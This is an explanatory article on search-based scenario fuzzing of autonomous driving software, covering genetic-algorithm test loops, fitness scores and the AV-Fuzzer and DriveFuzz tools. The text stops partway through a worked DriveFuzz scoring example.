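# Search-based fuzzing of autonomous driving systems

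## How a scenario fuzzer works

Search-based fuzzing tests the software that drives autonomous vehicles. A program called a fuzzer creates short traffic scenarios, runs the driving software through each one in a simulator, and measures how close the software came to an accident or a traffic offence. The fuzzer keeps the scenarios that came closest, alters them slightly, and runs the altered versions. After hundreds or thousands of runs, the tester has a collection of situations in which the software hit another car, ran a red light, or stopped and never started again.

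Scenario fuzzing exists because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and nobody wants to stage them there. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at one long-established carmaker which testing problems still trouble them. One of the twelve answers was how to handle an infinite space of test scenarios. A fuzzer searches that space for dangerous scenarios instead of trying to cover all of it.

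### The driving system and the simulator

The system under test is an autonomous driving system (ADS), the software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls the vehicle. Most ADSs are modular. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Perception turns the data into objects (a lorry, a cyclist, a red light) and locates the vehicle on its map. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a route to the destination, then keeps revising a trajectory that respects the traffic rules and avoids obstacles. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, the sensors record the changed scene and the cycle repeats.

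Descriptions differ on where one stage ends and the next begins. Kim, Liu and colleagues put prediction inside perception in *DriveFuzz*, their 2022 paper on the fuzzer of that name. The cycle matters more than these boundaries, though. They point out that a small error in a measured distance may have no visible effect when engineers test perception alone, but may then cause the planner to choose a path into an obstacle. Scenario fuzzers test the whole system at once to catch such errors.

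Some newer ADSs are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network maps sensor data directly to driving actions, with no separate modules. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners, of whom 80 worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. Interest in end-to-end systems is probably greater than that split suggests, since the two questions that practitioners rated highest in Song and colleagues' study, at 4.40 out of 5, both concern such systems. A scenario fuzzer can test either design because it only needs to set up a scene and record how the car moves.

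The car that the ADS drives is the ego vehicle. Every other simulated road user is an NPC (non-player character), and the fuzzer controls its behaviour. The simulator supplies the rest of the world. In CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a game engine, a server renders the sensor data, computes the physics and tracks every road user, while a client program sets the scene through a programming interface. CARLA also includes city maps, adjustable weather, a traffic manager for background cars and a recorder that can replay a run exactly, which makes it much easier to find out why the car crashed.

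In each frame of a run, the ADS receives sensor readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator applies these commands to the ego vehicle, moves the other road users and renders the next frame. The run ends when the ego vehicle reaches its destination or something goes wrong. Slow rendering doesn't affect the test if simulated time can pause, so Kim and colleagues synchronize the ADS with the simulator's clock instead of real time.

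Early fuzzers also often used LGSVL, a simulator from the electronics firm LG. LG suspended its development on 1 January 2022, and *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes reusing fuzzers that depended on it as problematic. CARLA is now the most widely adopted simulator for evaluating ADSs, but it also changes between versions, so a collision in one version may not recur in another. Its release list has version 0.10.0, on a new graphics engine, in December 2024, and then 0.9.16 in September 2025.

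Simulators differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce real sensing and vehicle physics. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts CARLA, a high-fidelity simulator, with simplified simulators that skip the sensors, give the ADS the true positions of everything around it and reduce the car to a few equations of motion. The simplified simulators run faster but can miss failures that depend on realistic perception or physics.

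### Why software fuzzing does not carry over unchanged

Fuzzing is an old technique for testing ordinary programs. A modern software fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds. It picks one, changes (mutates) it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a human to inspect. If the input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made this method popular. It adds light instrumentation to the program's branches at compile time, so that each run records the jumps it took between blocks of code (*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, 2026). Its successor AFL++ has 32 ways of mutating an input, from flipping one bit to deleting a block of bytes, and applies between 2 and 16 of them in a row. Such fuzzers perform hundreds of millions of mutations, according to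 *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025).

Fuzzers for driving systems can run far fewer tests than that. In the high-fidelity simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used, one scenario takes from tens of seconds to several minutes. At one minute a run, one machine completes 1,440 tests a day. Cheng and colleagues found that throughput grows almost linearly with the number of simulators run in parallel, but a hundred simulators would still complete only 144,000 runs a day. Some researchers try to save runs with a surrogate model, a learned model that quickly predicts the result of a simulation without running it. An accurate surrogate is hard to build because it has to approximate the behaviour of the entire ADS in traffic.

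Scenario fuzzers also differ from traditional fuzzers in their input. Traditional fuzzers work at the level of bits and, according to *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018), are "unaware of the input structure". A driving test case, called a scenario, is highly structured. It consists of a map, a route, the weather, and the starting states and behaviour of the NPCs. The template that Cheng and colleagues use has a model, a route and a start time for every vehicle and pedestrian, a position for every obstacle, and the durations of the green, yellow and red lights. Flipping random bits in a file like this would mostly produce files that do not load. Scenario fuzzers therefore change meaningful fields within sensible ranges, and they have to reject physically impossible results, such as two cars in the same spot.

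Code coverage guides the search well when fuzzing ordinary programs, but it is close to useless for an ADS. An ADS consists of many small programs that run in loops on a stream of changing data, and Kim and colleagues report that its code coverage saturates quickly, regardless of how well the testing is going. Neural networks make the problem worse because a typical network performs the same arithmetic on a picture of an empty road as on a picture of a child in the road. Counting executed lines therefore does not distinguish an uneventful drive from a near miss.

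### The loop

Scenario fuzzers take their guidance from the movement of the vehicles instead. The usual procedure is a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection:

1. Seed. The fuzzer starts from one or more seed scenarios, from which it derives variants. A seed is often an uneventful drive.
2. Mutate. It makes random or guided changes to one or more fields of a scenario: another speed for an NPC, heavier rain. The scenarios that it runs and ranks together form the population.
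3. Simulate. The ADS drives through every scenario in the population while the simulator logs positions, speeds and collisions.
4. Check the oracle. The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run contains a violation, such as a collision or running a red light. The fuzzer saves every scenario that the oracle flags.
5. Score. Each run receives a fitness, a graded score for how close it came to a violation.
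6. Select. The fitter scenarios survive and become parents; the fuzzer drops the others.
7. Repeat. The fuzzer returns to step 2 with the survivors, until it has spent the testing budget, which is a number of simulations or of computing hours.

One round of mutating, running, ranking and selecting is called a generation. From the second generation on, many fuzzers also use crossover, which makes a new scenario by combining parts of two existing ones. Cheng and colleagues built their testing platform around the same cycle, with mutation, execution, oracle, feedback and selection as exchangeable parts. Published fuzzers differ mainly in how they implement these parts.

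A fuzzer can select parents by tournament instead of always taking the top of the ranking. It draws a few scenarios at random and picks the best of them as a parent, so a middling scenario is sometimes chosen. Sorokin and colleagues use tournaments because they favour high fitness while keeping some diversity. Their mutation step perturbs each field with a fixed probability, which keeps most children near their parents, and they discard any child that repeats an earlier scenario, since running it again would waste a simulation.

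A search that keeps only the scenarios closest to a collision tends to fill its population with near copies of one scenario and find the same collision repeatedly. Researchers therefore count unique violations, those that differ from the ones already found by more than a stated threshold. Some fuzzers also rank scenarios on several goals at once to keep the population varied. Several unique violations may still come from one software fault, so their number can exceed the number of bugs.

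### Why a yes/no oracle cannot steer

The fuzzer scores each run because nearly every run is safe, and the oracle alone can't guide the search among safe runs. If a population of twenty scenarios produces no collision, the oracle returns the same result for all twenty. Without scores, the fuzzer would have no basis for ranking the scenarios and could only try new ones at random until one happened to cause a collision.

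A fitness score ranks the scenarios in which the oracle finds no violation. Its most common component is the minimum distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the run. Kim and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle that passes one foot from a pedestrian. The oracle reports no violation, but a slight mutation could turn the scenario into a collision. Scenarios similar to a near-failure often fail, so the search uses its few simulations on variants of the scenarios with the smallest distances.

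This works only to the extent that the score reflects danger. Minimum distance cannot detect a red-light violation on an empty road. It can also overrate harmless scenes, since a car overtaking normally in the next lane passes within a couple of metres. It also ignores how a run unfolds over time. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) describes three cars at a T-junction, one of which has to brake twice, once when another car is 5 m away and again when the third is 7 m away. The run scores 5 m, the same as if the second encounter had never happened, although two forced stops in a row make the scene a promising one to mutate further. *SimADFuzz* replaces the single number with a learned model that takes in the whole sequence of positions and speeds. This is a reasonable fix, but the model needs training, and plain distance remains the easiest score to understand.

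### One generation by hand

In a cut-in scenario, another car (the NPC) moves in front of the ego vehicle on a straight road. Sorokin and colleagues describe their version with four fields: the ego vehicle's target speed, the distance at which the NPC begins to move over, the duration of the manoeuvre and the difference in speed. This example uses three: the initial gap between the cars, the NPC's speed and the moment of the cut-in. The ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

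The numbers that follow are invented, and a toy formula stands in for the simulator. In the toy, the ego vehicle holds its speed until the NPC moves over, takes one second to react, and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it is no longer closing in. Let the NPC start *G* metres ahead, drive Δ*v* metres per second slower than the ego vehicle, and cut in after *t* seconds. The minimum distance is then

*d* = *G* − Δ*v* × (*t* + 1) − Δ*v*² / 8

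The middle term is the distance lost before the brakes engage, and the last term is the distance lost while braking. A result of zero or less means a collision.

The seed has a gap of 30 m, an NPC at 16 m/s and a cut-in after 2 s. It is perfectly safe, with 16 m to spare. Mutation produces four variants:

| Variant | Gap at start | NPC speed | Cut-in after | Minimum distance | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
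| A | 20 m | 16 m/s | 2.0 s | 6.0 m | no |
| B | 26 m | 14 m/s | 2.0 s | 3.5 m | no |
| C | 33 m | 12 m/s | 1.0 s | 9.0 m | no |
| D | 24 m | 16 m/s | 4.0 s | 2.0 m | no |

The fuzzer has no access to the formula. The simulator returns only the last two columns, and the last one doesn't help with selection, so the fuzzer uses distance to keep D and B and drop A and C.

The fuzzer crosses the two survivors, B and D. Child E takes its gap from D and the other two fields from B, which gives 24 m, 14 m/s and 2.0 s. Child F takes the remaining values, so it has 26 m, 16 m/s and 4.0 s. Mutation then changes one field in each child, moving E's cut-in from 2.0 to 2.5 s and reducing F's gap from 26 to 25 m.

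F comes within 3.0 m, which is worse than its parent D. E crashes because the cars are only 9 m apart when the NPC moves over, and the ego vehicle is 6 m/s faster. The gap shrinks by 6 m during the ego vehicle's one-second reaction time, and the remaining 3 m are too few for it to avoid a collision by braking at 4 m/s². The oracle flags this crash as the first violation, in the second generation.

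The collision in E required both crossover and mutation. Crossover alone would have left E with 1.5 m to spare, and applying the same half-second delay to B alone would have left 0.5 m. A better driver would have avoided the collision by braking at 7 m/s². It is partly luck that the collision was avoidable. If E had also inherited D's cut-in time of 4.0 s, the gap would have closed to zero by the time the NPC moved over, and no ADS could have prevented the crash. The collision oracle does not distinguish between avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

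### Where the approach came from

The word "fuzz" comes from a class assignment that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1980s. The assignment, which Miller (2008) reproduces alongside *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, asked students to write a "fuzz" generator, a program that outputs a random stream of characters, and use it to try to break as many Unix utilities as possible. The generator used no seed inputs or feedback; later tools, most notably AFL, added both.

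Scenario fuzzing also grew out of search-based testing, which treats the choice of a test as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a number that shrinks as the system nears failure, and an algorithm looks for the inputs that make it smallest. Engineers used this on single driver-assistance functions, such as emergency braking, before anyone tried it on a complete ADS. A few numbers describe such a test. The emergency-braking scenario in Sorokin and colleagues' experiments still takes this form, with three fields: the ego vehicle's speed, the distance at which a pedestrian starts to cross the road, and the pedestrian's speed.

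From 2020 on, scenario fuzzers combined the cycle of seeds and mutations from software fuzzing with the fitness function from search-based testing, and applied them to a whole ADS instead of a single function. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, search-based testing of individual modules was more common in research institutes than in industry. Song and colleagues selected 16 papers on methods for testing end-to-end systems, and half of them use search or constraint solving to generate scenarios.

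## AV-Fuzzer, a genetic algorithm over the moves of nearby cars

AV-Fuzzer was the first scenario fuzzer that other researchers widely copied. Li, Li and colleagues built it at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA and tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS (*AV-FUZZER*, 2020). The tool changes only how a few nearby cars speed up, slow down and change lanes. The road, the weather and the ego vehicle's destination stay fixed for the whole search, so every crash arises from Apollo's reactions to those cars.

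### Encoding a scenario

The tester first sets up a road, some NPCs with their starting states, and a list of manoeuvres those NPCs may make. Li and colleagues let an NPC head for a new target speed between 0 and 41 m/s (148 km/h), keep to its lane, or change lane. A scenario consists of one sequence of manoeuvres for each NPC. In genetic algorithm terms, the scenario is a chromosome, and a gene is one manoeuvre by one NPC at one time step.

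Kim and colleagues later went through the released source code. It cuts a scenario into five time slices and always uses two NPCs, which start from the same two positions every time. In each slice, each NPC has a target speed and one of three moves: straight on, left lane or right lane. A chromosome might look like this (the values are invented):

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 |
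|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPC 1 | 12 m/s, straight | 25 m/s, left | 25 m/s, straight | 20 m/s, right | 6 m/s, straight |
| NPC 2 | 10 m/s, straight | 10 m/s, straight | 14 m/s, straight | 14 m/s, straight | 14 m/s, right |

NPC 1 pulls out, overtakes, moves back in and then slows sharply. Whether this endangers anyone depends on where the ego vehicle is by then. The chromosome has no row for the ego vehicle, whose path Apollo chooses during the run, so the fuzzer has to simulate a scenario to find out what happens.

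Ten genes with three possible moves each give 59,049 scenarios, even with the speeds left out. At an average of 3.6 minutes per run, trying them all would take about 148 days.

### The safety potential

To rank scenarios, AV-Fuzzer uses a quantity called the safety potential, written δ. It comes from Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a group that overlaps heavily with AV-Fuzzer's. They wanted to know at which moments a hardware or software fault inside an ADS would do the most harm. The definition is

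δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

Here *d*<sub>safe</sub> is the farthest the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is the distance it needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. On a straight road, a car braking from speed *v* at a constant rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages *v*/2 over that time, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The car has enough room to stop if δ is positive, but not if δ is negative.

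In a motorway example from Jha and colleagues, the ego vehicle is doing 33.5 m/s when another car starts to move into its lane, and δ drops from 20 m to 2 m. The ego vehicle is still safe, but a single corrupted throttle command at that moment pushes δ below zero, and even full braking can't prevent the crash.

AV-Fuzzer measures δ four times a second. The simulator has to pause for every measurement, so a finer interval would slow the runs further. The fitness of a run is the smallest value in it:

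*F* = min over *t* of δ<sub>*t*</sub>

In one of the crashes that AV-Fuzzer found, Apollo was following an NPC that ran into the back of a stationary car and stopped abruptly. Apollo began to brake when it was 7.3 m away and travelling at 41 km/h (11.4 m/s), but according to Li and colleagues it needed at least 8.75 m to stop. The last row of the table uses their figures. The two rows above it assume that Apollo had been closing on the stopped car at a steady 41 km/h, or about 2.85 m per quarter of a second.

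| Time before braking | Gap (*d*<sub>safe</sub>) | Stopping distance (*d*<sub>stop</sub>) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 13.00 m | 8.75 m | 4.25 m |
| 0.25 s | 10.15 m | 8.75 m | 1.40 m |
| 0 s | 7.30 m | 8.75 m | −1.45 m |

Once the car brakes as hard as the formula assumes, δ stops changing, because each metre it travels shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre. So the run scores −1.45 m, which means Apollo needed another 1.45 m of road to stop in time. It would have hit the car in front at about 17 km/h. Under the table's assumption, braking a quarter of a second earlier would have been enough to avoid the collision.

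Unlike plain distance, the safety potential takes speed into account. The same 7.3 m gap at 10 km/h would score about +6.8 m. But Jha and colleagues compute *d*<sub>safe</sub> as the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path, which doesn't account for the car ahead usually moving too. At the braking rate that Apollo's figures imply, roughly 7.4 m/s², a driver at 33.5 m/s who keeps a sensible two-second gap of 67 m has a δ of about −9 m, although nothing is wrong. A search that minimises δ will therefore select partly for fast, close following.

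The fitness function in the released code may also be cruder than the formula. Li and colleagues define δ both along the road and across it, while Kim and colleagues describe the fitness in the code as the longitudinal distance to the NPCs.

For their oracle, Li and colleagues count a crash only if the ego vehicle is at fault because it failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or to give way to a vehicle with the right of way. They took the first rule from a real accident in which a Tesla on Autopilot accelerated into the vehicle in front of it, and the second from one in which a Google test car moved into the path of a vehicle coming up from behind.

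### How the search moves

The search starts from a population of four randomly generated scenarios, each with a positive δ at the first time step. Mutation picks a manoeuvre at random and, with a probability of 0.3, replaces it with another from the allowed list. Crossover picks one NPC from each of two scenarios and, with a probability of 0.4, swaps them. Each NPC keeps its full sequence of moves, so a sequence with an awkwardly timed cut-in passes intact into the new scenario. Li and colleagues tried several values for the two probabilities and kept the pair that led to violations soonest.

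AV-Fuzzer chooses scenarios for the next generation by roulette-wheel selection, in which each scenario's chance of being picked is proportional to its score. High-scoring scenarios usually survive, but a low-scoring one sometimes does too, which is useful if it contains one car with promising moves.

Li and colleagues define the score as something to minimise, but then explain that the wheel favours scenarios with higher scores. Taken literally, the wheel would favour the safest scenarios, and a negative δ could not be the width of a slice. The tool must therefore invert the score somewhere, for instance by subtracting δ from a constant, but they give no formula for this step. Suppose two scenarios have a δ of 2 m and 10 m. Subtracting from 100 gives them slices of 98 and 90, so the more dangerous one wins 52% of the spins. Subtracting from 12 gives them slices of 10 and 2, so it wins 83%.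 Two implementations that both follow the published description could therefore search quite differently. Tournament selection doesn't have this problem, as it only compares scores.

When the genetic algorithm finds a near miss, meaning a scenario with a very low δ, it pauses and runs a subroutine called the local fuzzer. The local fuzzer fills a new population with that scenario, doubles the mutation rate and searches for five generations with the same fitness function. If this search produces a more dangerous scenario, the new scenario replaces the original in the main population. The genetic algorithm then resumes.

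Doubling the mutation rate can move the search away from a near miss, because a mutated gene can take any allowed value. An NPC that was doing 10 m/s may then be doing 40. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, built a successor on AV-Fuzzer's architecture that changes an NPC's speed by at most 6 m/s, and only in the moments before the NPC reaches the spot where its path meets the ego vehicle's. They compared two stripped-down versions of their tool, and the one with these targeted changes found 7 types of collision on average, while the one with random changes found 4.

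AV-Fuzzer restarts the genetic algorithm when the current fitness is no better than the average over the last five generations. To choose the new population, it generates 1,000 random candidates, works out the path each NPC would follow, and measures how far those paths, sampled once per second, lie from the NPC paths in every scenario it has already tried. It keeps the candidates that differ most. This selection is practical because it needs no simulation; simulating 1,000 candidates would take 60 hours.

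However, the comparison covers only what the NPCs would do, so the restart cannot detect when two very different traffic patterns cause the same mistake in Apollo.

### Thirteen violations in twenty hours

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator on two roads, a freeway and an urban street. Every vehicle started from rest. They ran each tool for ten hours per road, or about 167 simulations at 3.6 minutes each.

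AV-Fuzzer was compared with a random fuzzer, which made up new NPC manoeuvres for every scenario, and with adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent looks for ways to make a simulated system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee and Kochenderfer (2018) had demonstrated the method on a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

| | AV-Fuzzer | Adaptive stress testing | Random fuzzer |
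|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, freeway | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Violations, urban | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Violations, total | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Time to first violation, freeway | 177 min | 296 min | none found |
| Time to first violation, urban | 162 min | 224 min | not reported |

AV-Fuzzer caused a violation about once in 26 runs, compared with once in 333 for the random fuzzer. The evidence that it outperforms adaptive stress testing is weaker. On the freeway, AV-Fuzzer found five violations and adaptive stress testing found three, a difference that could easily be luck, and Li and colleagues report no repeated trials. The comparison also slightly favors AV-Fuzzer, because Lee and Kochenderfer designed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely path to a failure, not as many failures as possible.

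Li and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the search space. Reinforcement learning depends on meeting the same situation repeatedly, but an NPC's path hardly ever repeats in a detailed simulator. A genetic algorithm can work from a few trials. This explanation is plausible for a budget of 167 runs, but it gives little basis for predicting the results with larger budgets.

The AV-Fuzzer paper also credits the local fuzzer. It started from five near misses on the freeway and eight on the urban street, the same as the number of violations on each road. This suggests that each near miss led to one crash, although the paper doesn't state this. The paper also says that removing the local fuzzer *reduces* the mean time to a violation by about 1.8 times, which would mean that the local fuzzer slows the search down. That sentence is in a list of reasons why AV-Fuzzer is fast, so the wording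 is almost certainly backwards, and the search took about 1.8 times as long without the local fuzzer. The mean times for adaptive stress testing, 300 minutes on the freeway and 200 on the urban street, are also swapped, since it found three violations in 600 minutes on the freeway and two in 600 minutes on the urban street.

### The same five crashes

Li and colleagues sorted the 13 violations by vehicle paths and probable cause and arrived at five types:

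1. An NPC overtakes, squeezes in just ahead of the ego vehicle and slows down. Apollo has detected it coming from behind but doesn't anticipate the cut-in, and runs into the back of it.
2. Apollo sets out to pass two slow NPCs in one long curve. The NPCs speed up, Apollo sticks to its plan, and it drives along between two lanes until it hits one of them.
3. A slow NPC drifts in from the next lane. In one case Apollo took its speed to be 0 m/s when it was really 4.56 m/s. In another the prediction was right, but the planner chose to overtake across the NPC's path.
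4. The NPC ahead crashes into a stationary car, as in the worked example, and leaves Apollo too little room to stop.
5. Two NPCs drive side by side, and Apollo takes them for a single vehicle in the adjacent lane. It keeps accelerating towards the one in its own lane.

The causes on the list are spread over perception, prediction and planning, which is good evidence that testing the whole ADS is worthwhile. The first type resembles a real accident in Fremont that the self-driving company Pony.ai reported to California's motor vehicle department. According to the report, a Tesla overtook a Pony.ai test car and merged in front of it, and the test car hit the Tesla from behind. Li and colleagues reviewed all the crashes and judged that they could have been avoided by earlier braking, swerving into a free lane or better perception.

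The search then ran for another 90 hours on each road and found 46 more violations, for a total of 59 in 200 hours. All 46 were variants of the same five types. The rate fell from 0.65 violations an hour in the first 20 hours to about 0.26 afterwards. In 200 hours, adaptive stress testing found only the first and third types, and the random fuzzer found only the first.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search had saturated. That is fair, but it doesn't mean Apollo had only five weaknesses. AV-Fuzzer used two NPC vehicles, fixed starting positions and two stretches of road, and it detected only crashes between vehicles. It could not have found a fault that appears only with rain, a pedestrian or a red light. Other teams soon went further with DriveFuzz, which mutates the whole scene and scores driving quality, and AutoFuzz, which learns from earlier runs which scenarios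 to try.

### Later reruns

AV-Fuzzer's design was simple enough that several people reimplemented it. The GitHub account mfkiwl hosts a version for Apollo 6.0, and researchers at Singapore Management University archived another as *Reimplementation-AVFuzzer* (2023). Researchers have used such copies to test AV-Fuzzer on newer versions of Apollo, nearly always as a baseline for comparison.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared AV-Fuzzer with random testing on Apollo 7.0, using two ten-hour runs in each of four road situations. AV-Fuzzer kept its advantage, averaging 36.4 violations to random testing's 7.5. Its crashes were only slightly more varied, with an average of 6.8 distinct combinations of where the NPCs were, what the ego vehicle did and who caused the crash, against 5.6 for random testing.

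AV-Fuzzer also didn't reach its first failure any sooner, needing 93 runs on average where random testing needed 79. It was slightly quicker in three of the four situations, but much slower in the last, a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, which raised its average. With two trials per situation, this looks like a tie. A tie also makes sense, because a fitness function can only steer the search towards danger once some scenario in the population has come close to it.

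In another comparison, Yang and colleagues ran four fuzzers for six hours each. AV-Fuzzer found 3 unique violations and their own *SimADFuzz* found 35. This overstates the gap, because 20 of the 35 were lane invasions and 11 were cases of the ego vehicle getting stuck, neither of which AV-Fuzzer looks for. The other 4 were collisions. *PAFOT* (2024) makes a more pointed criticism, that AV-Fuzzer often uses its search on manoeuvres far from the car under test. PAFOT is a rival tool that steers NPCs into set positions around the ego vehicle.

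Chen and colleagues explain most clearly why the crashes repeat. They ran AV-Fuzzer on Apollo 7.0 three times, with 1,600 simulations each time, on the longest straight road of LGSVL's San Francisco map. It caused 302 collisions on average, about one in every five simulations, and these fell into 5 types, or 6 at best. Chen and colleagues drew up their own list of types, so the match with Li and colleagues' number is a coincidence. In 100 consecutive simulations that they examined closely, collisions came in clusters descended from the same parent scenarios, and every collision in a cluster was of the same type. Near copies had taken over the population, and scenarios that were dangerous in some other way, but not yet close to a collision, died out before they could develop.

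Their remedy keeps most of AV-Fuzzer, including the random restart, but measures a scenario's fitness by the number of conflicts it contains. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same spot within three seconds of each other. After every five generations, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to a second stage, which tries to turn those conflicts into crashes. On the same road and budget, this version caused 310 collisions on average, almost the same number as AV-Fuzzer, but they were of 11 types.

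## DriveFuzz, mutating the whole scene and scoring the quality of the driving

DriveFuzz, which Kim and colleagues published in 2022, searches a much larger range of scenarios than AV-Fuzzer, which is limited to two cars on a fixed stretch of road. DriveFuzz adds cars, pedestrians and slippery patches to a scene, changes the weather, and checks for traffic offences and stranded cars as well as crashes. It ranks scenarios by how badly the ego vehicle drove, with distance to other road users as only one term in the score.

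DriveFuzz tested two ADSs in CARLA. Autoware is a full modular system from 2015 that qualified in 2017 to run driverless vehicles on public roads in Japan. Behavior Agent is a driver written by CARLA's developers, with route planning, collision avoidance and some traffic rules. DriveFuzz doesn't need the source code of either, because it only sets up the scene and reads the car's position, speed and other physical states.

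### One survivor per cycle

The search starts from 40 seed scenarios. Kim and colleagues picked five kinds of road (city street, highway, interchange, intersection and roundabout) and made eight routes for each by choosing random start and end points nearby. The seeds have sunny weather and no other road users. Before fuzzing, the ADS had to complete every seed without a violation, so any later violation should be due to something the fuzzer added.

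DriveFuzz then works through the seeds one at a time, repeating the same cycle on each:

1. It adds one new component to the scene, either an NPC or a puddle.
2. It mutates that component, or the weather, and runs the result. It does this a fixed number of times, always starting from the same scene.
3. If a run contains a violation, it saves the scenario and leaves the seed.
4. If no run does, it keeps the variant with the worst driving score, which becomes the starting scene for the next cycle, and drops the others.

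If DriveFuzz finds no violation within a maximum number of cycles, it moves on to the next seed. With five cycles of ten variants, for example, a seed takes at most 50 runs, and the last scenes contain five added objects.

DriveFuzz does not use crossover, and only one scene per cycle has offspring. This suits a tester with only a few hundred runs, because every run explores variations of the worst scene so far and there is no roulette-wheel selection to calibrate. Components also enter the scene one at a time, so after a crash the newest component is the obvious one to check first. Leaving a seed at its first violation also guards against a problem that Chen and colleagues found in AV-Fuzzer, where descendants of one dangerous scenario kept producing the same crash.

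This simplicity also creates risks. DriveFuzz permanently discards runners-up, even those that were dangerous for a different reason, and it cannot combine a hazardous junction from one scene with a hazardous puddle from another. Each cycle mutates only the newest component or the weather, so a car that survived the first cycle keeps its position and path from then on, even if they turn out to be unhelpful. The score to beat also resets at the start of every cycle, so the survivor can be a milder scene than its parent. Finally, DriveFuzz ranks each variant on a single run, although CARLA does not always produce the same result twice.

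### What the fuzzer can change

| Component | What varies | Parts of the ADS it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Route | start and destination | sensing, perception, planning |
| NPC | vehicle or pedestrian, start, destination, path, target speed, way of moving | sensing, perception, planning |
| Puddle | position, size, friction | planning, control |
| Weather | rain, cloud, wind, fog, wetness, standing water, direction and height of the sun | sensing, perception |

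The puddles are invisible, like black ice. The ADS only finds out about one when the tyres lose grip.

Kim and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether DriveFuzz mutates the route. Their overview includes it among the mutated elements, but in their list of fuzzing actions it changes only with the choice of seed. Two of the Autoware bugs they report require only an awkward destination, and a seed with such a destination should have failed its trial drive. Presumably the route did change during fuzzing, or the team found these bugs while preparing the seeds.

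Each NPC moves in one of four ways:

- On autopilot, it drives or walks lawfully to its destination, with perfect knowledge of the traffic.
- In manoeuvre mode, it carries out a timed sequence of moves: straight on, left lane, right lane.
- In linear mode, it travels in a straight line to its destination and ignores everything in between.
- An immobile NPC stays where it is.

An NPC's type and way of moving stay fixed once it exists, while its position, destination, speed and path can mutate.

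A tester can also narrow the search with one of four mutation strategies. The adversarial strategy adds only vehicles that manoeuvre close to the ego vehicle, for instance by cutting in. The congestion strategy adds only autopilot traffic, which fills the road with vehicles that obey the law. The entropy strategy adds linear and immobile NPCs, which represent reckless drivers and careless pedestrians. The instability strategy adds only puddles. DriveFuzz can also pick a strategy at random after every round. The results list 23 of the 33 new bugs under "all strategies" and ten under a single strategy, so most of the bugs did not depend on one particular kind of disturbance.

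Random mutation would often produce impossible scenes, so DriveFuzz limits both positions and speeds. The spatial limit keeps NPCs at least a few metres apart at the start and outside buildings and other fixed objects. If a position breaks this rule, the fuzzer draws another. It needed 300 retries on average and 2,000 in an extreme case, but each retry takes little computation. Speeds are also capped, for example at 20 mph (32 km/h) for vehicles and 6 mph (10 km/h) for pedestrians. A run starts only after everything has loaded, so no car can suddenly appear during it.

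Together these rules exclude the easiest way to cause a crash, a pedestrian who stands still until the car arrives and then leaps in front of it. No movement mode lets a pedestrian wait and then leap, and pedestrians can't run that fast. The 32 km/h speed cap also rules out cut-ins at motorway speed, which AV-Fuzzer could test because its cars could aim for 148 km/h. The rules don't make every crash avoidable, since a car in linear mode can still drive straight into the ego vehicle's side or back.

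### The driving-quality score

Code coverage could not guide the search. It levelled off at about 32% when Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware for six hours, although the car went on committing new violations. They turned to road-safety statistics instead. According to the US traffic safety agency, reckless or clumsy driving accounts for 52% of fatal accidents with a known cause, and American insurers already set premiums by counting hard braking, hard acceleration and hard turns. DriveFuzz counts similar events:

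score = −(#ha + #hb + #ht + #os + #us + *c*/*md*)

- #ha and #hb are the numbers of simulation frames with hard acceleration and hard braking, meaning at least 0.6 g, or about 5.9 m/s².
- #ht counts frames with a hard turn. The steering angle must be at least 20 degrees, and the sideways speed divided by that angle at least 0.18.
- #os and #us count frames with oversteer and understeer. In oversteer the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the driver steered; in understeer the front tyres lose grip and it turns less. DriveFuzz estimates both with fuzzy logic (no relation to fuzzing), a method that grades how true a statement is between 0 and 1. It counts a frame at 0.4 or above.
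- *md* is the minimum distance to any NPC during the run, in metres, and *c* is a weight that the tester can set.

A calm drive on an empty road scores zero, and everything else is negative. The lowest score survives.

Here are two invented runs from the same cycle. In run A, a pedestrian crosses in the rain, and the ego vehicle brakes late and passes half a metre from the pedestrian. In run B, the ego vehicle slides on a puddle in a bend, with nobody within 20 metres.

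| | Run A, pedestrian | Run B, puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Hard acceleration (frames) | 0 | 4 |
| Hard braking (frames) | 3 | 0 |
| Hard turning (frames) | 0 | 2 |
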